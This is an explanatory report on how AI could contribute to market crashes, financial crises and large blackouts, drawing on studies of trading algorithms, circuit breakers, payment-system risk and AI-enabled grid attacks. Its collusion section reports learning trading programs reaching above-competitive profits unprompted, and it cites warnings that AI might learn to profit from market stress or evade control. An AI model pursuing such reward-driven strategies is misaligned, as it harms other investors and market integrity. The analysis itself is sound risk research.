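The selling program followed a fixed rule and did not learn, so the crash is evidence about automation more than about modern AI. An AI agent told only to sell a set amount by a deadline could make the same mistake. An agent that also watched prices might pause, as many firms' automatic systems did, but pausing can also do harm when many firms do it at once, as in the second half of the crash.

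### Trading systems that learn to collude

The 2010 program followed its owner's instructions, but a program that learns from its own profits can arrive at a strategy that nobody chose. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) provides the clearest demonstration, a simulation in which trading programs earned profits above the competitive level without any agreement, communication or instruction to cooperate.

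The programs act as speculators who know an asset's true value. They profit by buying when the price is below that value and selling when it is above, but their own orders move the price towards it. If they trade too heavily, they compete away their own profit.

A simple example shows why restraint pays. Two speculators know that a share priced at $100 is worth $112, and its price rises by $1 for every 1,000 shares they buy between them. With the paper's formulas for competitive and fully collusive trading, and with random orders from other people left out, the results are:

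| Orders | Price | First speculator's profit | Second speculator's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both buy 4,000 (competition) | $108 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| Both buy 3,000 (full collusion) | $106 | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| First buys 4,000, second buys 3,000 | $107 | $20,000 | $15,000 |

Both do better by buying 3,000 each, but either can gain $2,000 by cheating once. If they trade repeatedly, the threat of retaliation can remove this temptation. If one knows that cheating will lead both to buy 4,000 in each of the next two rounds, it expects to lose $2,000 per round, or $4,000 in total, which is more than it gains by cheating.

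Human colluders could work this out in advance. Dou and colleagues instead used Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. Each program keeps a table with an estimated value for every possible order in every situation. A situation consists of the last price, the last asset's true value and the current asset's true value. The simulation allowed 31 prices, 10 values and 15 order sizes, so the table has 46,500 entries. After each trade, the program updates one of them:

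new estimate = 0.99 × old estimate + 0.01 × (profit + 0.95 × best estimate for the next situation)

The last term accounts for the future by lowering the value of an order that makes the next round worse. The programs choose orders at random at first, then increasingly choose the order with the highest estimated value.

Collusion emerged in two ways, depending on how much of the trading was random. When there was little random trading and many investors ignored news about the asset's value, how aggressively the speculators had traded could be inferred from prices. The programs learned to trade cautiously after a moderate price move and aggressively after a large one. This worked like a threat to retaliate, although the programs had no concept of a rival or a punishment. Profits were about 10% above the competitive level, roughly three quarters of the way from competition to full collusion.

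Dou and colleagues tested this explanation by disturbing the market after the programs had settled. A disturbance equal to about 0.25% of a program's usual order caused no reaction on average. Disturbances of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all made the programs trade about equally aggressively in the next round. When the researchers removed the last price from the programs' memory, the extra profit disappeared. This is strong evidence that, in this setting, the programs used the price to detect departures from cautious trading.

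When random trading was heavy, the price was too noisy for that, but the programs still made extra profits because of a flaw in how they learned. If a large order coincided with unfavourable random trades and lost heavily, the program gave it a low value and seldom tried it again. If the same order coincided with favourable trades, the program kept using it until its average result became clear, so only the underestimates lasted. Luck affects large orders most, so the programs gradually abandoned them, and this raised profits for every program. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity". When they forced one program to trade more aggressively for a round, the other did not retaliate.

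Several assumptions limit what the simulation can show about real markets:

- The speculators know the asset's exact value, and each asset lasts for only one round.
- The main tests have only two speculators. With light random trading, the extra profit shrinks as the number rises from four to nine.
- In the main tests all speculators use the same algorithm with the same settings. An earlier version of the paper by Dou and colleagues says this sameness helps both kinds of collusion but isn't strictly necessary.
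- The programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle.

At one round per second, 20 million rounds would take more than three years of trading on a US stock exchange. A firm would have to do most of the training in a simulated market, as Dou and colleagues say hedge funds often do. Programs trained separately would then trade against unfamiliar rivals in the real market, and the main simulations don't show whether the programs would still cooperate.

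Whether this counts as "collusion" is disputed. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and the Wharton paper denies that there was any agreement or intent. His objection is strongest in the heavy-noise case, where the programs learn badly. Dou and colleagues accept that some earlier researchers might not count that case as collusion. Other investors pay for the extra profit whatever it is called, but the term matters legally because competition authorities usually look for communication or shared intent.

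The harm in the simulation is gradual and falls well short of a crash. Prices contain less information, assets are mispriced more often, and the market becomes less liquid, so an order of a given size moves the price further. Lower liquidity could worsen a later crash by raising the feedback figure, but the simulation did not test this.

Manipulation goes further than collusion, because the trader creates a misleading price or a disturbance to profit from it. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that AI models might learn that they can profit from periods of stress, and then act to make such periods more likely. As in Dou and colleagues' simulation, a system rewarded only for profit has no reason to avoid a profitable strategy that harms the market. But the programs in that simulation learned to restrain their trading, and the results are not evidence that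 trading systems would learn to cause a crisis.

### Many traders with the same advice

Traders who rely on similar models can also buy or sell together without acting strategically. VoxEU's *How AI can undermine financial stability* calls this "risk monoculture" and lists it among the ways AI could destabilize finance, alongside malicious use and systems that evade control.

Suppose 100 funds each have $10 million to sell, and each uses a model that has a 10% chance each day of mistakenly telling it to sell. Mistaken sales average $100 million a day whether or not the funds share a model. If the models err independently, the chance that more than 30 funds sell on the same day is far below one in a million. If all the funds use one model, there is a 10% chance each day that all 100 sell at once, for a total of $1 billion. A market that can comfortably absorb $300 million would almost never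 have trouble if the models err independently, but would have it about every ten days if the funds share one.

Real funds would differ in their instructions, data and limits, so they would fall between these extremes. A shared signal to sell also does less damage if other investors recognize the mistake and buy.

The economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann argue that AI will make financial crises faster and more violent. In a crisis, an AI system, like a human manager, can either sell its holdings and withdraw its credit or stay invested and help the market recover. VoxEU's *AI financial crises* summarizes their conclusion that stress which once took days or weeks to develop could unfold in minutes or hours.

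The argument depends on what economists call strategic complementarity, which here means that an investor has more reason to sell when others do. Suppose a fund loses 2% if it sells immediately. If it stays, it loses 10% if the others sell and nothing if they stay. The expected loss from staying is 10% times the chance that the others sell, so the fund should sell if that chance is above 20%.

Faster selling leaves less time to get out and can make each sale move the price further. If staying would now cost 20% when others sell, the fund should sell as soon as the chance of a sell-off exceeds 10%. A rumour that raised the chance to 15% would have been harmless before, but would now start a sell-off. Danielsson and Uthemann argue more generally that AI can make previously safe conditions dangerous.

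The same logic can calm a market. If each system predicts that the others will stay in the market, it has reason to stay too, and it may make that prediction sooner than a person would. Danielsson and Uthemann accept that AI could be stabilizing, depending on the severity of the shock and the objectives its owners set. Their argument is theoretical, so it explains how AI could speed up a crisis but doesn't measure how often it would.

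Experimental evidence gives some reason for optimism about herding, in which traders copy others when their own information points the other way. In 2025, the Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee gave language models a trading task that earlier researchers had used to study herding among people.

In such a task, an asset might be worth either $0 or $100, with equal probability, so its price starts at $50. Traders act in turn, and each receives a private hint that is right 70% of the time. Suppose the first trader gets a favourable hint and buys, and the price rises to $70 to reflect it. If the second gets an unfavourable hint, the two hints cancel out, so the second trader should value the asset at $50 and sell at $70. A second trader who buys anyway because the first one did is herding.

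Hansen and Lee found that the language models relied mostly on their private information and herded less than the human traders in the earlier work. This suggests that AI advice could reduce the kind of bubble in which people buy only because others are buying. But Hansen and Lee could get the models to herd when herding was profitable by explicitly telling them to maximize profit. The models also showed some human-like biases.

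This experiment deals with a different cause of joint selling from the one in Danielsson and Uthemann's argument. Earlier trades matter in the laboratory task because they reveal information, whereas in a run they matter because they make it more expensive to stay, and a perfectly rational trader may have to follow them. A model that never copied anybody in the laboratory might still be among the first to sell in a run.

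The laboratory traders also receive different private hints, which makes their decisions more independent. If a hundred funds ask similar models to interpret the same central bank statement, their "private" information may be almost identical. They could then sell together even if every model ignored what the other funds were doing. The experiment therefore weakens the case that AI will copy the crowd, but it does little to reduce the danger that shared signals will lead funds to make the same trades.

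### False news

Fake reports can give many traders the same reason to sell, even if their models have nothing in common. In the clearest case, which did not involve AI-made content, hackers took over the Associated Press news agency's Twitter account on April 23, 2013, and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Barack Obama. Within minutes, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell by about 140 points, or 1%. The companies in the S&P 500 briefly lost about $136 billion in market value. Prices recovered within minutes of the report being denied.

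On May 22, 2023, a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on social media. It was probably made with AI, and some of the accounts that shared it had paid verification marks that made them look trustworthy. The S&P 500 dipped by about 0.3% and recovered soon after local officials said there had been no explosion.

The false report from a trusted news agency moved prices about three times as far as the convincing picture from obscure sources. This suggests that the supposed source of a story matters at least as much as the quality of the fake, though two cases can't establish a rule, and the 2023 dip was small enough to be partly ordinary movement. AI makes images, voices and articles cheaper to produce, but it doesn't by itself give a forger control of a news agency's account.

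Both stories were easy to disprove because reporters could look at the White House and the Pentagon. A false claim about hidden losses at a bank would take longer to check, and customers might withdraw their money in the meantime. Even a sound bank can run short of cash if enough customers do this at once, so the false claim could put the bank in real trouble.

The damage also depends on market conditions. If a false report first lowered prices by 1%, the total fall would be 2.5% with the feedback figure of 0.6 from the earlier example, and 10% with a figure of 0.9. A forger could do far more harm when buyers are already scarce, as they were on the afternoon of May 6, 2010, than on a quiet day.

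### How much trading uses AI

Computers have carried out much of the trading in large markets for years, but most published figures don't separate programs that follow fixed rules from those that learn. Dou and colleagues report that the SEC has approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning, and that leading hedge funds are increasingly adopting AI. These examples show that learning systems have reached real markets, but not how much money they control.

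British data suggest that fully autonomous AI was still rare in the financial industry in 2024. In a survey published that November by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 75% of firms used AI. About 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. The survey covered the whole industry, including customer service and fraud detection, so it is weak evidence of the share of AI in trading.

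In its April 2025 assessment, the Bank warned that as AI is used more in financial decisions, firms relying on similar models or data might take similar positions and then react to stress in the same way. The International Monetary Fund had raised related concerns in October 2024, when it found that AI's share of patent applications on algorithmic trading had risen from 19% in 2017 to more than 50% in every year since 2020. Patents show what firms are interested in, but firms may never use what they patent.

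In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, reported that authorities were still at an early stage in monitoring AI use. They lacked comparable data and common definitions. This makes it hard to tell whether many funds depend on the same model, or which systems started a sudden price move.

None of the market shocks described here has been attributed to a modern AI trading system. The 2010 selling program followed a fixed rule, human hackers wrote the false 2013 report, and AI's only direct contribution to these shocks was probably the 2023 image. But trading records alone would not show whether several firms had sold on the advice of the same model. After the 2010 crash, investigators had a record of every E-Mini trade and still disagreed about what the main seller had done.

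## What keeps a market crash from spreading

Most safeguards against a market crash respond to falling prices or unpaid debts, whatever the cause, so they would work in much the same way if an AI trading system had started the selling. The first safeguards to act stop trades at extreme prices within seconds. Later ones absorb losses so that one firm's failure doesn't cause another's. These safeguards are much less useful against an attack that stops payments.

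### Stopping trades

The first limit on a US share's fall is its price band. Under NYSE's *Plan to Address Extraordinary Market Volatility*, which all US stock exchanges follow, a data processor averages the share's price over the previous five minutes and sets the band's limits above and below that average. For most of the day, the limits are 5% for large companies and 10% for most smaller ones, according to *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016). If the average is $100 and the limit is 5%, nobody can trade the share below $95. If sellers offer shares at $95 and buyers don't take them all within 15 seconds, the share's main exchange pauses trading for at least five minutes.

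Price bands stop shares from selling for a penny, as some did in the 2010 flash crash, but they don't prevent a steady decline, because the average price that sets the bands falls too. A share that lost 1% a minute would lose 45% of its value in an hour without ever reaching the limit, because it would stay within about 4% of its average.

Market-wide halts deal with a fall in most shares at once. They stop trading in all US shares and options when the S&P 500 drops far enough below its previous close. NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) gives the three current thresholds, shown here for an index that closed at 6,000 the day before.

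| Fall | Index level | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 5,580 | Trading halts for at least 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 13% | 5,220 | Trading halts for at least 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 20% | 4,800 | The market closes for the day | The market closes for the day |

Suppose bad news at 10:00 a.m. lowers this index by 2%, the feedback figure is 0.9, as in the earlier example, and each round of selling takes a minute. The index passes the 7% threshold in the fourth round of further selling, so trading halts at about 10:04. If nothing has changed when trading resumes at about 10:19, the index passes 13% about five minutes later and trading halts again until about 10:39. The two halts delay the fall by half an hour but don't reduce it. The total still approaches 20%, and a little more bad news would close the market for the day.

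If the first halt brought back enough buyers to cut the feedback from 0.9 to 0.6, the fall would end at about 10%. A halt therefore helps only if something changes while it lasts. Reporters might disprove a false story, or a firm might switch off a faulty program. But if a hundred funds rely on the same AI model, and the model receives the same data at 10:19 as at 10:04, it will probably still produce a sell signal.

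The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day. If the index recovered after the first halt and then fell 7% below the previous close again, trading would halt again only if the fall reached 13%.

Exchanges can also cancel trades made at absurd prices, as they did after the 2010 crash. This keeps a brief error from causing a permanent loss that might bankrupt someone, but cancelling trades can take hours and can hurt traders who helped the market recover. A trader might buy a share for $1 during a crash and sell it for $40 a minute later. If the exchange cancels only the purchase, the trader has sold a share they don't own. Traders who fear this may stop buying during a crash, when their purchases would help most.

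### Absorbing losses

When prices fall, people who have lost money may be unable to pay what they owe. In many markets a clearing house stands between buyer and seller, so that neither depends on the other to pay. It takes a deposit, called initial margin, from each member firm. At least once a day it collects variation margin from members whose positions have lost value and pays it to those whose positions have gained. When prices move sharply, it can demand more margin within hours.

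If a member can't pay, the clearing house closes that member's positions and draws on several funds in turn. Suppose the loss is $900 million. The failed member's margin might cover $600 million, its contribution to a shared default fund $100 million, and the clearing house's own money $50 million. The other members' contributions to the default fund would then cover the last $150 million. This spreads a loss that might have bankrupted one trading partner, but a large enough loss would reach every member.

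Bank capital is the part of a bank's funding that it doesn't have to repay, mainly its owners' money. A bank with $100 billion in assets and $8 billion in capital can lose 3% of its assets and still have $5 billion in capital, so its depositors lose nothing. Capital absorbs losses immediately, but a bank has to build it up beforehand.

As a last safeguard, a central bank can lend cash to a bank, often on the same day, and take securities as collateral, so the bank doesn't have to sell them in a falling market. The loan must be repaid, though, so it can't rescue a bank whose losses are larger than its capital.

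### The US halts of March 2020

The current US market-wide halts had their first real test in March 2020, when fear of COVID-19, not AI, drove share prices down. The S&P 500 crossed the 7% threshold on four days in less than two weeks, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a study by the exchanges and the industry's self-regulator.

| Date | Halt began | Largest fall that day | Fall at close |
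|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | 8.01% | 7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9.58% | 9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | 12.18% | 12% |
| March 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | 9.83% | 5.2% |

The mechanism worked. More than 9,000 shares and funds stopped trading on time, and shares of every company in the S&P 500 were trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The weakest point was the link with futures. Staff at the futures exchange CME learned of each halt on a conference call and stopped trading on their exchange by hand about a minute later. Traders exchanged about 4,400 futures and options contracts in those gaps. Options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that arrived after the halts had begun.

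It is harder to tell whether the halts calmed investors. The MWCB Working Group concluded that they apparently did, because price quotes became steadier after trading resumed. But its members either ran the halts or were advisers from large trading and investment firms, and prices might have steadied anyway. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* provides better evidence because it compares the change in an affected group with the change in a comparison group, a method called difference-in-differences. It found that halts made prices more volatile just after reopening, but also increased trading and encouraged people to buy the shares that had fallen most.

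The US central bank, the Federal Reserve, also cut interest rates to nearly zero on Sunday, March 15, but the index fell 12% on Monday. On Tuesday it announced a lending facility for short-term debt markets, and the index rose 6%, helped by news of a government stimulus plan. The fourth halt came on Wednesday. The halts gave people time to react, but the eventual recovery can't be credited to them alone. The SEC made the rules permanent in March 2022 (SEC, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing*, 2022).

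### When safeguards make a fall worse

On August 24, 2015, trading pauses in individual securities may have made prices less reliable. Selling was heavy before the market opened, and the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) reports that the most actively traded fund tracking the S&P 500 was already down more than 5%. The worst trouble was in exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold baskets of assets but trade like single shares. Trading firms normally keep an ETF's price close to the value of its basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. They can't do this safely if many of the shares in the basket aren't trading.

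That morning, nearly half the shares that ETFs held didn't begin trading when the New York Stock Exchange opened, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Price bands set off 1,278 trading pauses during the day. More than 80% of them involved ETFs and similar products, according to InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24*. Gerig and Murphy count 302 of 1,569 ETFs that paused, so many must have paused several times.

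Gerig and Murphy found that the ETFs with the largest jumps in trading volume were seven times as likely to pause as those with the smallest, and that the ETFs that lost the most waiting orders were five times as likely to pause as those that lost the fewest. This shows that heavy selling met a shortage of buyers, but it doesn't show that missing share prices drove the buyers away. An ETF that tracks the Nasdaq 100 also had extreme price swings, although the shares it holds trade on a different exchange, so late openings in New York can't be the whole explanation.

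Most of the ETFs that paused in Gerig and Murphy's sample first did so between 9:30 and 9:45, when the price bands were twice their normal width. Regulators later removed this doubling at the open (Markets Media, *Short take limit up limit down for life*). The exchanges reviewed 2025 in the LULD Plan's *LULD 2025 Annual Report* and found no need for further adjustment.

China's market-wide halts did worse. Under rules introduced in January 2016, a 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day, C3S reports. On January 4, the first day, trading stopped at about 1:13 p.m., and the market reached the 7% limit soon after trading resumed, according to CFA Institute's *China’s Circuit Breaker* (2016). On January 7, the market was open for only 29 minutes, according to CISI's *Circuit breakers*. Regulators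 suspended the halts that day, Fortune's *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016) reports.

CISI suggests that the halts encouraged panic. When the market was down 4%, investors had reason to sell at once in case a halt stopped them from selling later. But investors had another reason to sell that week. According to Monash Lens' *Just another bad day in the office for China's lonely stock traders* (2017), a ban on sales by large shareholders was due to expire on January 8, and some analysts expected those shareholders to sell more than 1 trillion yuan of shares.

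Something similar happened in the United States on October 27, 1997, when a fall of about 4.5% in the Dow Jones Industrial Average stopped trading for half an hour. After trading resumed, the index lost another 200 points in 24 minutes and reached the second limit, at about 7%, which closed the market for the day. The industry later concluded that the limits were too low, and that the short gap between them and the threat of an early close may have added to the selling.

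Economists call this possible rush to sell before a halt the "magnet effect", and the evidence for it is mixed:

- Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, built a model in which prices become much more volatile as a halt approaches, which makes the halt more likely. Their market data support the model's predictions.
- *Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior?* used price data from within each trading day in China and found no magnet effect between the 5% and 7% limits.
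- The research arm of the World Federation of Exchanges, a trade body, found that US traders held back just before the halts of March 2020, as Global Trading reports.
- The MWCB Working Group points out that the S&P 500 fell 6.07% on March 11, 2020, without going on to 7%, and that after the four halts it stopped falling at various levels short of 13%.

The American evidence comes from very few days. Three of the four halts began within six minutes of the opening, which left little time for a rush to sell. The present US limits also give investors less reason to hurry than China's did, because the 7% and 13% halts last only about 15 minutes and those two limits are six percentage points apart. Investors would have the most reason to hurry near the 20% limit, which closes the market, but no fall since 2012 has come close enough to test this.

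Margin requirements can also speed up a fall. Suppose a fund owns $100 million of shares, bought with $80 million of borrowed money and $20 million of its own. Its lender requires the fund's own money to be at least 20% of the holding. If the shares fall 5%, the holding is worth $95 million and the fund's own share drops to $15 million, which supports a holding of only $75 million. The fund must then add cash or sell $20 million of shares. If the lender also responds to the unstable market by raising its requirement to 25%, a fund that adds no cash must sell $35 million in total. Each margin call protects the lender, but the sales reduce the value of the shares that other borrowers hold.

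### A market with few brakes

Forced sales dominated the cryptocurrency crash of October 10, 2025, in which AI had no known role. At 4:50 p.m. that Friday, US President Donald Trump announced a 100% tariff on Chinese imports. White notes in *Anatomy of a crypto meltdown* that conventional markets had already closed. *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* (FTI Consulting, 2025) explains that crypto markets trade around the clock and lack automatic halts. Exchanges forcibly closed the positions of borrowers who no longer had enough margin.

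FTI Consulting puts the total at more than $19 billion in about a day. Amberdata's *How 3.21b vanished in 60 seconds* reports $9.89 billion over 14 hours, 70% of it within 40 minutes. Both figures measure the size of the closed positions, which is larger than traders' losses. Bitcoin fell more than 14% from that day's high, and the token ATOM briefly dropped from $4 to $0.001 on the exchange Binance, according to CoinShares' *Billions in liquidations*. Price bands like those on US shares would have blocked the trades at $0.001.

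Losses spread between crypto products. CryptoNewz's *The $19 Billion Liquidation That Shook Crypto* reports that USDe, a token meant to be worth about $1, fell to $0.65 on Binance and set off more forced sales. CryptoSlate's *A blip in ‘Uptober’* describes how some exchanges also closed the positions of traders who were making a profit, because the losing traders couldn't pay them. This "auto-deleveraging" kept the exchanges' debts from growing, but a trader who owned bitcoin and had bet on a price fall to offset any loss could lose that protection during the crash.

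Insider Monkey's *When Leverage Meets Tariff Fears* attributes a 2.71% fall in conventional markets to the tariff announcement. If that figure is the day's fall in US share prices, the fall came before both the 4:50 p.m. announcement and the forced crypto sales, so neither could have caused it. The weekend then gave stock investors more than two days to assess the news. The forced sales also mainly affected crypto traders who had borrowed heavily. Losses might have spread further if banks had lent those traders large sums.

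US shares may not have such a long break from trading in future. The exchanges' LULD Plan gave December 6, 2026, as the expected start of overnight trading, and the SEC approved price bands for it that year. FindKnowDo's *Exchanges Propose Price-Band Protections for Overnight Stock Trading* describes the proposed bands as 20% limits with no automatic pauses. An exchange could still halt trading in a share for the rest of the session. A cascade that began late in the evening would therefore meet wider limits, and stopping it would depend more on someone being available to intervene.

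### When a crash becomes a financial crisis

A fall in prices makes investors poorer, but it becomes a financial crisis when banks and other lenders can no longer pay their debts or supply credit. Households that own shares outright can lose half the value of those shares without missing a payment. Investors who borrowed to buy may be unable to repay, because their debt stays the same when the asset loses value.

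Short-term funding can turn a manageable loss into a failure. The bank that lost 3% of its $100 billion in assets still has $97 billion in assets and $5 billion in capital. Suppose $30 billion of its funding is overnight loans, and the lenders refuse to renew them. If a hurried sale brings only 80% of the assets' value, the bank must sell $37.5 billion worth to raise the $30 billion. It loses $7.5 billion, which is more than its remaining capital, and becomes insolvent. A central bank could have prevented this by lending it $30 billion against the same assets.

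Lenders might reasonably refuse to lend even to a sound bank, because they may not know which banks have suffered losses and so withdraw from all of them. Trading halts do little about this loss of confidence, because depositors can still withdraw money and overnight loans still fall due.

### Attacks on payments and clearing

An attack on payment systems could make firms miss payments even if prices haven't fallen. For example, a clearing house might need to collect $2 billion from some members one morning and pay it to others. If the payment system is down, the members that owe money can't pay even though they have it, and the others don't receive cash they may need for their own bills. The clearing house must then decide whether the missed payments are defaults. If it applies its normal rules and closes the members' positions, it could start the forced selling that those rules are meant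 to prevent.

| Safeguard | Use if payments or clearing fail |
|---|---|
| Price bands and halts | They can stop trading, but existing debts still fall due |
| Cancelling trades | It works only if the trading records are intact |
| Margin and default funds | They cover losses, but members can't send new margin |
| Bank capital | It absorbs the cost of the attack but doesn't restore access to accounts |
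| Central-bank lending | It can replace missing cash only if the central bank can still send it |

Losing a clearing house would be harder to work around than losing one bank. Members would not know exactly what they owed, and many could not move their positions elsewhere quickly. Intact copies of the records help, as do backup systems that don't share the same flaw. Authorities could also give members more time to pay, although firms waiting for the money might then need emergency loans.

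Central banks and other financial authorities gave these risks more attention in 2026. In May, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) warned that extreme losses from cyberattacks could cause funding strains and doubts about banks' solvency. City AM's *IMF warns AI cyberattacks could trigger global financial crisis* also quotes Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey, who said frontier AI could "crack the whole cyber risk world open". The IMF also said AI can help banks find and fix weaknesses.

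In July the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors risks to the whole financial system, warned that frontier AI could make attacks faster and leave less time to respond. Its scenarios included coordinated attacks on payment, clearing and settlement systems, and it said severe incidents could cause bank runs. Cyprus Mail's *CBC urges stronger cyber resilience amid AI risks* (2026) reports that the European Central Bank gave banks until October 31 to submit plans to handle AI-enabled attacks.

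Christodoulos Patsalides, governor of the Central Bank of Cyprus, argued in November that a cyberattack on even a fairly small institution could set off a wider crisis. According to Cyprus Mail's *CBC governor warns that cyberattacks threaten global financial stability* (2026), he cited about 800 publicly disclosed attacks worldwide in 2025 that had a political dimension or targeted critical infrastructure, twice as many as in 2022. The figure covers all sectors and doesn't show how many attacks used AI, so it is weak evidence about the danger to clearing houses.

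*Central banks concerned about global payments systems attacks, study shows* (Jones, 2026) describes a survey of 25 central banks by the think tank OMFIF and the security firm Giesecke+Devrient. More than 70% of the banks said that a 24-hour total failure of key payment systems would be a "critical" or "significant" threat to financial stability. Only 8% said that offline payments would be widely available during such a failure. Where offline payments exist, they often cover only urgent purchases such as food, medicine and fuel. Cash is another fallback, but according to the survey report, cash machines and distribution networks may no longer be able to meet a sudden surge in demand.

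## How AI could help cause a large blackout

A power grid stores little electricity, so its generators must constantly produce almost exactly as much as customers use. In North America, the generators turn in step and produce a current that completes 60 cycles a second. If a power station fails, the remaining generators slow down slightly and this frequency falls. If a large customer disconnects, the generators speed up and the frequency rises. Automatic devices called protective relays then react to dangerous conditions by disconnecting equipment before it is damaged. Each disconnection can put more strain on the remaining equipment, so a local fault can grow into a cascade.

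AI could help an attacker cause a blackout by switching equipment off or by damaging it. Operators can usually switch intact equipment back on within a day or so, but replacements for large generators and transformers take months to build and are often made to order. AI could also contribute to an accidental blackout through a bad forecast or the large amounts of power that data centres use.

### The size of a $100 billion blackout

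GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a 2026 report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, examines what an AI-enabled attack would have to do to cause $100 billion in economic damage. GovAI estimates that it would have to leave around 100 million people without power for roughly a week. This implies a cost per person:

$100 billion ÷ (100 million people × 7 days) = about $143 per person per day

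The US economy produces roughly $240 per person per day, so the estimate amounts to losing about 60% of normal output wherever the power is off. That seems reasonable, since some businesses have backup power and others can catch up later, but spoiled food and damaged equipment add to the cost.

GovAI also says that such a blackout would be roughly 10,000 times as disruptive as any recorded cyberattack on a grid. Comparing it with the December 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid gives a similar result. That attack cut off power to about 225,000 customers, according to CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. SANS, a security training organisation, reports that all of them had power again within three to six hours.

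| | Ukraine, 2015 | GovAI's scenario | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without power | 225,000 customers | 100 million people | About 440 |
| Duration | Up to 6 hours | 168 hours | 28 |
| The two multiplied | 1.35 million customer-hours | 16.8 billion person-hours | About 12,000 |

A "customer" is one connection, such as a household, so the number of people affected was larger. At 2.5 people per customer, the ratio would be about 5,000, which still rounds to four orders of magnitude. Most of the gap comes from the number of people, but an attacker who could cut power to 100 million people for six hours would still fall short by a factor of 28.

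### Why coordination is the hard part

GovAI considers two ways to cause such a blackout. Attackers could physically damage critical equipment, or trigger a cascading blackout and then sustain it. A cascade alone wouldn't be enough, because operators would start restoring power as soon as they could.

GovAI found no single, narrow technical obstacle on either path. Attackers appear to be limited mainly by their ability to coordinate many different skills across dozens to hundreds of targets. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the US system has about 3,300 utilities and 55,000 substations. Attackers would have to relearn much of how a utility works for each new one, unless it used the same equipment as the last. They would also have to keep their access to the first target while they prepared the others.

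Attackers are more likely to be caught with each target they add. If each target independently has a 2% chance of discovering the intrusion before the attack begins, the chance that at least one of n targets discovers it is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, the same formula as for failures crossing a boundary.

| Targets | Chance that at least one discovers the intrusion |
|---|---|
| 5 | 10% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 200 | 98% |

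One discovery wouldn't necessarily end the campaign, but it would make others more likely because utilities share warnings. A group able to attack any single utility on the list could therefore still have little hope of attacking them all on the same day.

AI might eventually weaken this limit. A human team would need to recruit and train more people to prepare ten times as many intrusions, but someone with a capable AI agent could run more copies of the agent. The copies would still need to avoid detection and act at the right moment, and they might all make the same error.

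GovAI concludes that the $100 billion scenario is a poor basis for adopting expensive safeguards designed specifically against it. An AI system that could enable low-skilled attackers to carry out such an operation would probably pose more serious risks in other fields. The most capable states may already be able to do it, and fear of retaliation or escalation appears to restrain them outside active conflict, so it is unclear how much AI would change the risk they pose. Both arguments are less convincing for smaller states and skilled criminal groups, which have more expertise than amateurs but may have less to fear from retaliation than major powers do.

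Attacks causing $10 billion in damage appear "qualitatively easier", in GovAI's words. At $143 per person per day, $10 billion equals about 70 million person-days without power, which could be 10 million people for a week or 70 million for one day. Each case removes one of the two hardest requirements. In the first, attackers could concentrate on one region and far fewer utilities. In the second, they would need to start a large cascade but wouldn't have to stop operators from repairing it. The figures are rough, since the daily cost of a blackout probably rises as backup fuel and food run out.

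GovAI therefore suggests that $10 billion may be a more useful threshold for deciding when an AI system needs stronger safeguards. A developer that took precautions only against attacks causing $100 billion in damage could release a model that helped criminals black out a large city for a week.

### Why estimates differ

The best-known earlier estimate is *Business Blackout*, published in 2015 by the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies. In its hypothetical attack, malicious software disables 50 generators in the north-eastern United States, which brings down the region's grid. The blackout leaves 93 million people without power across 15 states and Washington, D.C. (Fortune, 2015). The estimated total cost is $243 billion in the mildest version of the scenario and more than $1 trillion in the most extreme, in which the attackers disable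 100 generators.

These totals are two to ten times GovAI's $100 billion, for about the same number of people. Much of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. In the middle version of the Lloyd's scenario, the total is $544 billion over five years, but direct losses to businesses and households are $130 billion. The rest comes from wider economic effects, many of them far from the blackout, which the definition of a confined harm leaves out.

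The direct losses are close to GovAI's estimate once the length of the blackout is taken into account. The middle version assumes that half the power returns within three days and 90% within 21 days. If it returned steadily between those dates, the average person would be without power for about eight days:

$130 billion ÷ (93 million people × 8 days) = about $175 per person per day

GovAI's figure is $143, so the two studies roughly agree on what a week without power would cost. They disagree more about how hard such an outage would be to cause.

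The Lloyd's scenario assumes that losing about a tenth of generating capacity makes the whole grid fail. Grids keep reserves for sudden losses, and operators can cut off some customers to save the rest, so a loss of that size might cause a much smaller blackout. The researchers wanted to show insurers what an extreme but technically possible attack might cost them, so they had less reason to examine what could go wrong for the attackers. Insurance Journal puts the possible insurance claims at more than $70 billion. Fortune reports a "benchmark return period" of 200 years, which would mean a 0.5% chance each year, but this is a planning figure for insurers and isn't based on a count of past attacks.

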